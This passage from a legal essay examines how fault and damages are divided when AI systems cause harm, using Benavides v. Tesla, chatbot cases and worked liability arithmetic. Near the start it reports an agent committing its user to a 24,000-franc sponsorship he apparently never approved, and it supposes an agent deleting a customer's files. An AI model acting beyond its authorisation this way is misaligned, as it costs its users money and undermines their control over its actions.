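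Yao would instead start from the log of what passed between the user and the agent, and look for the point where the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Each stage of the interaction falls into one of three categories:

- In pure tool use, the person controls every step. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the agent makes recommendations and the person carries them out. Courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional advice.
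- In autonomous drift, the agent changes its own intermediate goals or acts without checking with the user. Courts would borrow from product liability and from the rules on employees who abandon their work for purposes of their own.

Yao applies the method to a case from March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people, but a complete log would show whether he had ever approved a payment of that size. In California, a law known as AB 316 would prevent the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence by itself.

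This method needs a full record of the instructions, the agent's plans, the tools it used and any requests for confirmation. It is probably the better method for the Davos case, where most of the relevant events happened between one user and one agent. It would be less useful for Williams, because the log would start when the analyst uploaded the still and end when she chose his photo. A graph could also include the database, both police forces and the magistrate.

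No known court decision supports either method. A party in an American case could present either through an expert witness, but the judge would first have to find it reliable, and nobody has measured how often either is wrong. Both also depend on evidence that people may not have kept. For example, the ACLU alleges that Detroit police made no audio or video recording of the line-up in which the contractor picked Williams.

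## How do courts divide fault among several parties?

A court that has traced a failure through the chain still has to decide how much each party pays. In an American trial the jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and elsewhere a judge normally does. There is no formula for the percentages. The American Law Institute's restatement of the law on apportionment recommends comparing how risky each party's conduct was, including whether the party knew of the risk, and how strongly it contributed to the harm. The rules for converting the percentages into money vary so much that they can matter more to the victim than the percentages do.

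Suppose the woman whose benefit stopped lost her flat, and her losses totalled £10,000. The court finds the benefits agency 50% at fault, the software company 30% and the payroll-data firm 20%.

### What happens if one party cannot pay?

Under several liability, a defendant with share *s* of a loss *L* owes *s × L*. The agency owes £5,000, the software company £3,000 and the payroll-data firm £2,000. If the payroll-data firm is bankrupt, the woman receives only £8,000.

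Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full £10,000 from any one of them, such as the agency. The agency could then demand contribution, a payment from another liable party towards a shared debt. The software company would owe it £3,000. Courts often divide a bankrupt party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. In Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman (1983), a California appeals court used this method to turn shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%. By the same method, the agency's 50% and the software company's 30% would become 62.5% and 37.5%, or £6,250 and £3,750.

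Several liability and joint and several liability differ in who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay. The victim bears it under several liability, and the other defendants bear it under joint and several liability. If everyone can pay, each defendant ends up paying the same amount under either rule. English courts generally apply joint and several liability when several parties cause the same damage, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does the same for companies liable for a defective product. The rule varies among American states.

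Joint and several liability can be harsh on a defendant who did very little wrong. In an example from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues' (2026) mock-juror study of several of these rules, a victim who loses $100,000 is 1% at fault, a rich defendant is 1% at fault and a poor defendant is 98% at fault. The victim could collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Many states have therefore adopted compromises. In some, a defendant can owe the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 51%. In California, a defendant can owe all of the victim's medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

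When liability depends on a threshold, it matters who counts as a separate party. In the Pennsylvania case Spencer v. Johnson, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. Neither share reached the state's 60% threshold, but the court added them together because an employer is responsible for its employees. At 64%, the employer became liable for all the damages. Under that approach, the official's share of the fault for the missed wage entry would count towards the agency's.

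Immunity causes a similar problem to bankruptcy. If the minister held the 20% share instead of the payroll-data firm, and couldn't be sued, the woman could again be £2,000 short under several liability. Some states prevent this. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Utah redistributes the shares of immune parties in proportion if they total less than 40%.

### What if the victim was careless too?

The agency might argue that the woman ignored a letter asking her to check her wage record. If *v* is the victim's share of the fault, most courts reduce what she can recover to *(1 − v) × L*. Some American states also bar her claim once her share reaches a certain level, and a few still use the old rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault at all defeats the claim. On a loss of £10,000, she could recover:

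| Rule | When she recovers nothing | If 10% at fault | If 50% at fault | If 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Only if the fault is all hers | £9,000 | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| 51% bar | Her share is more than half | £9,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| 50% bar | Her share is half or more | £9,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Contributory negligence | She has any share | £0 | £0 | £0 |

These amounts are also the most that a jointly liable defendant could owe her. Under a 50% bar, she recovers £5,100 if she is 49% at fault and nothing if she is 50% at fault, although no juror can measure fault that finely.

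### Benavides v. Tesla

In Benavides v. Tesla, a Florida jury had to divide fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering itself. According to Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), he was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and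 hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard also warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

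There was evidence against Tesla as well. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound an alarm. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla's manual said drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them switch it on elsewhere.

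Tesla also recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot but did not significantly restrict his use of it. Drivers who ignore repeated warnings to pay attention get a "strikeout", which disables Autopilot until they shift into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the journey that ended in the crash.

The claimants, Angulo and the representative of Benavides's estate, argued that the car was defective because it lacked software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

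### The crash data Tesla could not find

After a crash, a Tesla normally compresses its Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car detected. The claimants started asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla said it had found some video and log data but had never received the complete snapshot.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the claimants got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Both sides inspected them that October, but Tesla still did not produce the snapshot. The claimants' experts then recovered all of it and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had had the data on its servers since then. Tollefson (2025), in *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered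 data in fatal autopilot crash case*, reports that one of the claimants' lawyers had hired an anonymous hacker to help.

The claimants accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Tesla replied that it had searched in good faith and made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one. In April 2025 Bloom granted the claimants' request only in part. According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), she rejected the accusation of bad faith and found that the late disclosure had not harmed the claimants' case.

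The claimants could fill the gap in the evidence only because the police had kept the computers for more than five years. The lawyer who hired the hacker told Tollefson that the recovered data were pivotal in convincing the jury. Someone harmed by a credit score or a benefits decision has no second copy of the evidence held by the police.

### One third of the fault, $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025) reports. It set compensation at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Florida law makes each party liable for its own percentage, so Tesla owed 33% of the compensation, or about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim and are not reduced according to its share of the fault. Tesla's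 total was about $243 million.

McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million. He had already settled with the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum, so he was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury could still assign him a share. An individual driver is very unlikely to be able to pay $86 million, and under several liability the claimants cannot collect the shortfall from Tesla. Under full joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the entire $129 million, probably less whatever McGee had paid. With a 51% threshold, Tesla would have owed $42.6 million. It would have owed the same under California's rule if, as Tesla says, the compensation was entirely for non-economic losses such as pain and grief.

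McGee, the human in the loop, bore two thirds of the fault. He could see the road, had several seconds to react and only needed to brake, so he had real control and was not a moral crumple zone. Tesla's third is also easy to defend, because the company knew that drivers became inattentive and had 23 separate records of McGee doing so.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In November, it was still urging that court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court has not yet ruled.

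Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to Bloom, it wrote that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that the claimants' experts had only speculated that a different design would have changed his behaviour. The claimants reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about how safe it was, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

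McGee's carelessness does not rule out a second cause, but Tesla has a point about the but-for test, because one of the claimants' experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have picked up his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. That weakens the argument for blocking Autopilot on such roads or locking him out for longer after a strikeout. Automatic braking would have prevented the crash more directly, but the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that braking for obstacles outside the lane would also make cars stop for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind.

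The two sides also disagree about incentives. The Chamber, a business federation, warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if a reckless driver's misuse can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers says that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). It is hard to test either prediction with one verdict.

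The punitive damages are more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not a strong objection, because the percentages only compare the parties, and a company with a third of the fault can still have behaved very badly. Tesla has a better argument in Tesla v. Banner (2025), where a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on evidence that Tesla describes as materially identical. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter.

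Even if some punitive damages survive, Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes and that the US Constitution limits them to an equal amount. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement for the cap of three times. The appeal court's decision could leave Tesla with very different bills:

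| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
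| No punitive damages, and compensation cut as Tesla asked Bloom to do | $23 million | $0 | $23 million |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial, in which another jury might choose different percentages.

### When people blame the AI

The Benavides jury could divide fault only between McGee and Tesla. Jurors who thought Autopilot itself had performed badly had to assign that blame to one of them.

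A company might argue that no human is at fault because the AI acted on its own. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, its developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it can blame the user for giving the agent access to the files. AB 316 does not determine how the people and companies involved share the fault.

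Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors might share it. They recruited 199 people in the United States through an online platform and gave each of them two of four short stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. The stories were about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. The experiment had three phases:

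1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.
2. Nguyen and colleagues told them that the AI could not legally bear fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
3. Participants learned some of the rules on shared fault and divided it once more, while a calculator showed how much money the victim could collect.

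In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so in 97 answers in total.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared these answers with two benchmarks. The first assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's share of fault, as an employer does for an employee. In 71 of the 97 answers (73%), some of that share went instead to the user (31 answers), the victim (23) or both (17). The second benchmark divides the AI's share among the deployer, user and victim in proportion to the fault they already had. By that standard, blame shifted towards the victim or the user in only 26 of 95 answers (27%).

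Three participants show what this could mean in money. All three began by giving the victim of the leaked manuscript 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, but they redistributed the AI's share differently. If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the victim would receive:

| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers | If the user has no money |
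|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| The AI's share divided in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| More to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the larger amount from the deployer even if the user had no money. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon generally make careless defendants pay only their own shares, but already have a similar exception for toxic pollution. The proposal would not help if jurors shifted the AI's blame to the victim, because a victim's own share reduces her compensation under either rule.

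One objection is that jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third phase is somewhat reassuring, because only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that learned only rules without thresholds. But a few of the crossings look deliberate. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the story. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. After adjusting for earlier answers, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that learning about a threshold made an answer that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

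The experiment also tested whether people assign percentages consistently. Participants first answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When these answers made one party look more blameworthy than another, that party received at least as much of the fault 84% of the time. When two parties looked equally blameworthy, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% if the shares had been shuffled at random. People seem to be much better at ranking the parties than at assigning them percentages, which is a good reason to be wary of rules under which one percentage point decides the whole claim.

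The participants read short stories online alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may be ordinary changes of mind. In two of the stories, the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm, so it would be reasonable to move the AI's blame to someone else.

The experiment's greatest limitation for the chain is that it did not separate the developer from the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues reason that both are usually companies and can divide liability by contract. That may be realistic for two large companies, but smaller deployers often have to accept the developer's standard terms.

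### Colorado divides the fault between two links

Colorado has passed a law about this relationship, Senate Bill 26-189, which also defines meaningful human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless lawmakers or a court change it first. Its rules on shared fault apply to claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws when an automated system has materially influenced a decision about matters such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance or public benefits. The Act does not create a new right to sue.

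In such a case, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer. For example, if an employer uses a scoring tool that discriminates against older applicants, and one of them wins $50,000, a developer 60% at fault has a share of $30,000 and an employer 40% at fault has a share of $20,000. The Act does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows. It also does not assign any fault to the applicant unless existing law does.

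A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If a landlord used the hiring tool to choose tenants, the developer would normally owe nothing, and a rejected tenant would have to seek compensation from the landlord. The limit is fair to a developer whose customer ignores clear instructions. It also gives developers a reason to define intended uses narrowly, though a developer that advertises a tool for a purpose can still be liable for that use even if the manual excludes it.

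The Act also voids any indemnity, or promise to cover another party's liability, that protects a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in the discrimination. Without this rule, the developer's standard terms could require the employer to pay the developer's $30,000 as well as its own $20,000. The rule does not apply to a developer that gave the deployer the required documentation if the deployer then used the system for something else. Both sides can still buy insurance. For discrimination claims, Colorado has removed much of the freedom to shift liability by contract that Nguyen and colleagues rely on.

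Several provisions would help people trace a bad decision:

- Developers must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known limitations and material updates, and describe the types of data they used to train it.
- Within 30 days of a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role and how to request more information, including the name of the developer, the version number and the sources of the personal data.
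- Both must keep the records needed to show that they complied with the Act for at least three years, six times the EU AI Act's minimum for logs.

The Colorado records may still be less useful than they sound. The deployer's records "may include" the system's version, but the Act does not specifically require the deployer to keep the score or a record of what the reviewer saw. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

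The Act tells courts to divide fault only among developers and deployers. That probably leaves out three of the five links, which are the firm that only supplies data, the person who reviews the output, and the board or minister that authorises the system. The reviewer's employer would normally answer for her mistakes. The maker of a general-purpose model can also fall outside the definition of a developer if another company builds the model into a decision-making tool without the maker's knowledge. The Act still lets claimants bring other parties into a lawsuit under the usual procedural rules.

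The woman with the duplicate wage would get little from the Act even if she lived in Colorado. A data error that could happen to anyone is not discrimination. The Act also excludes some fraud-prevention technology, and that exclusion might cover the score that stopped her payments. Its definition of a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado" may not include a state agency. She would have to rely on the ordinary rules, and what she received would depend on which parties she could sue and whether they could pay.

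## Would one liable party work better than a chain?

Under the ordinary rules, the woman whose benefit stopped can win her case and still lose money if one party is immune or another is bankrupt. A single-payer rule would avoid this. In her case, the legislature would most naturally make the benefits agency the payer.

She would only have to show that the decision was wrong and caused her losses. The agency would pay her and then seek recourse from the other parties, and she would not have to take part in that dispute or wait for it to end.

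A law can name a single payer without making it strictly liable, so the victim still has to prove carelessness. Strict liability can also fall on several parties, as it does under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Most proposals for AI combine a single payer with strict liability, because a victim who has to prove carelessness still needs the payer's records to do it.

### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

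Britain has enacted a rule of this kind. Under Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays first when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. An injured cyclist does not have to prove that the manufacturer wrote bad software or that the owner neglected the vehicle. According to the legal scholar Goudkamp, Part 1 has been in force since April 2021 everywhere in the UK except Northern Ireland.

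The insurer pays less if the cyclist was partly to blame. Some public bodies do not have to insure their vehicles, so the owner pays instead. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* also stops insurers from limiting this liability in their policies, with one main exception. A policy can exclude a policyholder's own injuries if she made forbidden software changes or failed to install an update she should have known was critical for safety.

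Everyone else remains liable under the ordinary law. Once a court or a settlement has set the cyclist's compensation, the insurer can claim from anyone the cyclist could have sued, such as the manufacturer. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, it owes the cyclist the difference.

The insurer still has to prove a defect or carelessness to recover anything. The Act moves the hardest part of the case from an injured person to a company that has lawyers, engineers and many similar claims. An insurer can also charge more for cars with poor software, which puts indirect pressure on their manufacturers.

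The rule applies only while the car is driving itself, so it would not cover a crash like the one in Benavides v. Tesla, where the driver was supposed to watch the road. It also treats similar victims differently, because a cyclist hit by a human driver has to prove that the driver was careless, while a cyclist with the same injuries from a self-driving car does not. The Act also relies on two conditions that benefit decisions lack: car insurance was already compulsory, and a collision is easy to recognise.

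### Proposals for strict liability

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, made an early case for strict liability in accidents involving driverless cars. He expected existing law to deal with most of them. His proposal was for the few accidents in which nobody could find any fault, and he gave four reasons:

- People injured through no fault of their own should receive compensation.
- The companies that create the car can absorb the cost or spread it across their customers by raising prices.
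- Neither side has to pay for a long search for a fault that nobody can find.
- Companies may innovate more readily if they can predict their liability.

Vladeck also suggested treating the companies that build a driverless car as a "common enterprise". A court could then hold them jointly responsible without deciding which of them had made the mistake. The victim could collect from a single payer, and the law would not have to choose that payer in advance.

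*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, goes further and recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. Its main reasons are legal certainty, efficiency and common rules across the EU. Bertolini's 2020 study of the same name argues that whoever can best control and manage the risk should be strictly liable and serve as the "single entry point for litigation".

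That test is hard to apply to the benefit case. The software company could have tested for duplicate wages most cheaply, but only the agency could have given its officials enough time to open the payslips. A legislature has to make one of them liable before it knows which mistake will happen. The agency is probably the better choice, because the woman already knows it stopped her payments and it can choose its suppliers.

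The European Commission had taken a different approach in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have kept fault-based liability and left every party in the chain open to a claim, but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the system's output, and that the output had harmed her, the court would usually have presumed that the fault caused the output, though the company could have tried to prove otherwise.

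Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* explains that the proposal would have filled gaps in product liability law, such as discrimination. But according to the proposal's introductory text, the Directive did not need to cover harm that a person caused after merely taking an AI system's advice into account. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human decision. The agency could therefore have argued that the official's approval excluded the woman's claim. The experiments with doctors found that people often adopt a system's mistakes, which casts doubt on the Commission's reasoning.

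Bertolini considered neither the Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal sufficient for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Bertolini recommends strict liability, which the EU has not adopted.

### When a company blames its chatbot

Even without such laws, some courts have refused to let a company separate itself from its AI system. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, a passenger in British Columbia, had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow.

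The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* calls remarkable. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that the award was for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt needed to sue only one company, but its liability still depended on fault.

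In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a beauty clinic's chatbot that a contractor had built. In April 2025 the chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor had that qualification, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the contractor had trained it only on accurate text from the clinic's website. The clinic added that nobody could tell whether the mistake came from the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination of them.

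The court did not need to know, because it treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to communicate with patients, so the false answers were the clinic's own conduct. After the complaint, the clinic had easily blocked such answers with a new instruction and a word filter, which showed that it had enough control over the chatbot. The clinic was also responsible for its contractor. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. Eckert (2026) noted in *Liability for AI* in June that the judgment was not yet final.

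Several German courts have faced a similar question about Google, which both builds and runs its AI search features. In LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the Munich Regional Court considered AI summaries that linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Google's system had confused the publishers with other businesses, and none of the linked pages made that claim. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements and that users' ability to check the links did not excuse them. It reasoned that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations after a complaint, some victims would have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false statements.

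The Aachen Regional Court followed this reasoning in September 2026. Google's AI Mode had answered searches about a doctor by describing a suspension, a criminal conviction and employment lawsuits that all concerned another former professor. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the doctor wrote to Google the day he learned of the answer, but Google refused to act.

Other courts have been more cautious. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the Hamburg Regional Court also attributed an AI summary to Google in 2025, but required Google to act only after the victim had specifically shown that the statement was false. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over summaries that named cheaper imitations. The court found that Google did not direct the content and only provided the technical means to present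 what other websites said.

Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* points out that the summaries in the Berlin case repeated other websites accurately, while those in the Munich and Aachen cases invented connections. Trademark law also has its own test for when a company "uses" a name. But the courts still describe the same product in incompatible ways, and no higher court has resolved the conflict because Google settled the Munich case after announcing an appeal.

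The German claimants wanted a court order to stop the false statements, which German law let them get without proving fault. A claim for damages may be harder to win. The rulings therefore give more support to holding one company responsible than to making that company always pay damages.

### One loss of £100,000

Suppose the woman's losses come to £100,000. The court finds the payroll-data firm 10% at fault, the software company 30%, the benefits agency 35%, the official 10% and the minister 15%. The payroll-data firm is insolvent and the minister is immune.

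The agency also answers for the official's share because she is its employee, which brings its total to 45%. Under several liability, the agency pays £45,000 and the software company pays £30,000. The woman receives £75,000 and bears the remaining £25,000 herself.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full £100,000 from either the agency or the software company if the law makes them cover the minister's share. If they divide the missing shares in proportion to their own fault, the agency ends up paying 45/75 of the total, or £60,000, and the software company £40,000. If the law leaves out the minister's 15%, she can collect only £85,000.

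If the agency is the single payer, it pays her £100,000 and recovers the software company's £30,000. It gets nothing from the insolvent firm or the minister, and it chooses not to sue its own official. It ends up paying £70,000, twice its share of the fault.

| Rule | Woman receives | Agency's final cost | Software company's final cost | Woman's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £75,000 | £45,000 | £30,000 | £25,000 |
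| Joint and several, without the minister's share | £85,000 | £51,000 | £34,000 | £15,000 |
| Joint and several, with the minister's share | £100,000 | £60,000 | £40,000 | £0 |
| Agency as single payer, with recourse | £100,000 | £70,000 | £30,000 | £0 |
| The same, but a contract caps recourse at £12,000 | £100,000 | £88,000 | £12,000 | £0 |
| Agency as single payer, without recourse | £100,000 | £100,000 | £0 | £0 |

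The woman gets the same amount under a single-payer rule as under the fullest form of joint and several liability. The two rules differ in who bears the shares that nobody can collect. A legislature could remove that difference by letting the agency pass some of the missing £25,000 on to the software company.

The official's employment status can matter a great deal. If she were a self-employed contractor with no money or insurance, and the agency were not liable for her conduct, the woman would receive only £65,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability she could still collect £100,000, but the software company's share would rise from £40,000 to £46,154 because the agency had used a contractor instead of an employee.

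These calculations leave out the cost and uncertainty of recourse. If *L* is the loss, *s* is another party's share, *q* is the fraction of that share the payer can expect to recover and *k* is the cost of trying, the payer's expected final cost is:

*L* × (1 − the sum of *q* × *s* for all the other parties) + *k*

If the agency has a 60% chance of recovering the software company's £30,000 and must spend £10,000 on the lawsuit, its expected final cost is £92,000. The lawsuit is still worthwhile because it should recover £18,000 on average.

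All of this assumes that the single payer can pay. If the payroll-data firm had been the single payer, the woman would have received little or nothing, even though three solvent parties had also been careless. A single-payer rule for private companies therefore needs compulsory insurance, or a right to sue the others if the payer cannot pay.

### How much would the woman have to prove?

The best objection to the chain is that a victim may have to prove five cases. To recover even the £75,000 in the first row, she must prove that both the agency and the software company were careless, and she has no access to the software company's test records. If she loses against the company, she may receive only £45,000, unless the court reallocates the company's 30%.

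Defenders of the chain can reply that joint and several liability solves much of this problem. The claimant needs to win against only one solvent party, and she can choose the one whose fault is easiest to prove. Disclosure orders and presumptions like those in the AI Liability Directive would also help her. But she would still have to prove that someone was careless, and in some cases nobody was.

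Strict liability does not remove the need for proof either. A car collision shows that something went wrong, but a refused loan or stopped benefit does not, because many of those decisions are correct. If the agency had to compensate everyone who lost money after a decision, it would be paying people who were never entitled to the benefit, so the law has to define what counts as a wrong decision.

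This is easy for the woman, because her payslips show that she earned less than the system assumed. It is much harder for a rejected job applicant, since there may be no correct answer to who should have got the job. A single payer with strict liability therefore suits mistakes about facts and legal entitlements better than disputes over judgment.

### Would careless suppliers escape?

The best objection to a single payer is that careless companies further up the chain may never pay for their mistakes. Suppose the payroll-data firm is solvent after all. Its share of the woman's loss is £10,000, and the agency has a 60% chance of recovering it. The agency can expect to recover £6,000 from a lawsuit that costs £10,000, so it will not sue.

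One reply is that an agency can combine claims, which a single victim cannot do. If the same faulty wage file cost 50 people £100,000 each, the data firm's share would be £500,000 and the expected recovery £300,000. The agency could then afford a lawsuit ten times as expensive. Combining claims does not help with an unusual mistake that affects only one person.

Contracts are a bigger obstacle. As the table shows, a clause that limits the software company's liability to a year's fees of £12,000 would leave the agency with £88,000 of the loss. In a 2007 study, the legal scholar Florencia Marotta-Wurgler compared 647 software licences with the rules that would otherwise apply and found that almost all of them favoured the seller. She did not examine who paid after something went wrong. But Cobbe and colleagues describe the same imbalance in the market for AI services.

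Legislatures can restrict such clauses, as Colorado has done for indemnities in discrimination cases, or permit them for a good reason. The Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek recourse against a small software company whose component was defective, which may help start-ups find customers.

Contracts can also make a single-payer rule work better. Suppose more testing would cost the software company £20,000 and prevent an average of £40,000 in losses. If the agency must pay for those losses, it would gain by offering the company up to £40,000 extra for the tests, or by buying from a rival that already does them. But the agency has to know about the weakness and be able to negotiate, and it probably did not know that the model had never been given a duplicate entry.

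Dividing the loss can weaken the incentive to prevent it. If the software company always pays 30% of the losses, spending £20,000 on tests that prevent £40,000 of losses saves it only £12,000, so it has a financial reason to skip them. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and prevents losses of *B* benefits society when *c* < *B*, but a party that pays only a share *s* of the losses gains from it only when *c* < *s* × *B*. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams.

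Fault-based liability reduces the problem. A careful company pays nothing, while a company that is the only careless party may have to pay for the whole loss. The chain therefore gives good incentives when each party expects the others to do their jobs. But if the company expects the agency to be careless too, it can again expect to pay for only part of the loss.

*Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes a way to combine the two approaches, using an economic model of robots that a human operator partly controls. Operators and victims are liable if they are negligent. The manufacturer is strictly liable for accidents that happen when both were careful, which the paper calls "manufacturer residual liability". This gives operators and victims a reason to take care and manufacturers a reason to invest in safer robots.

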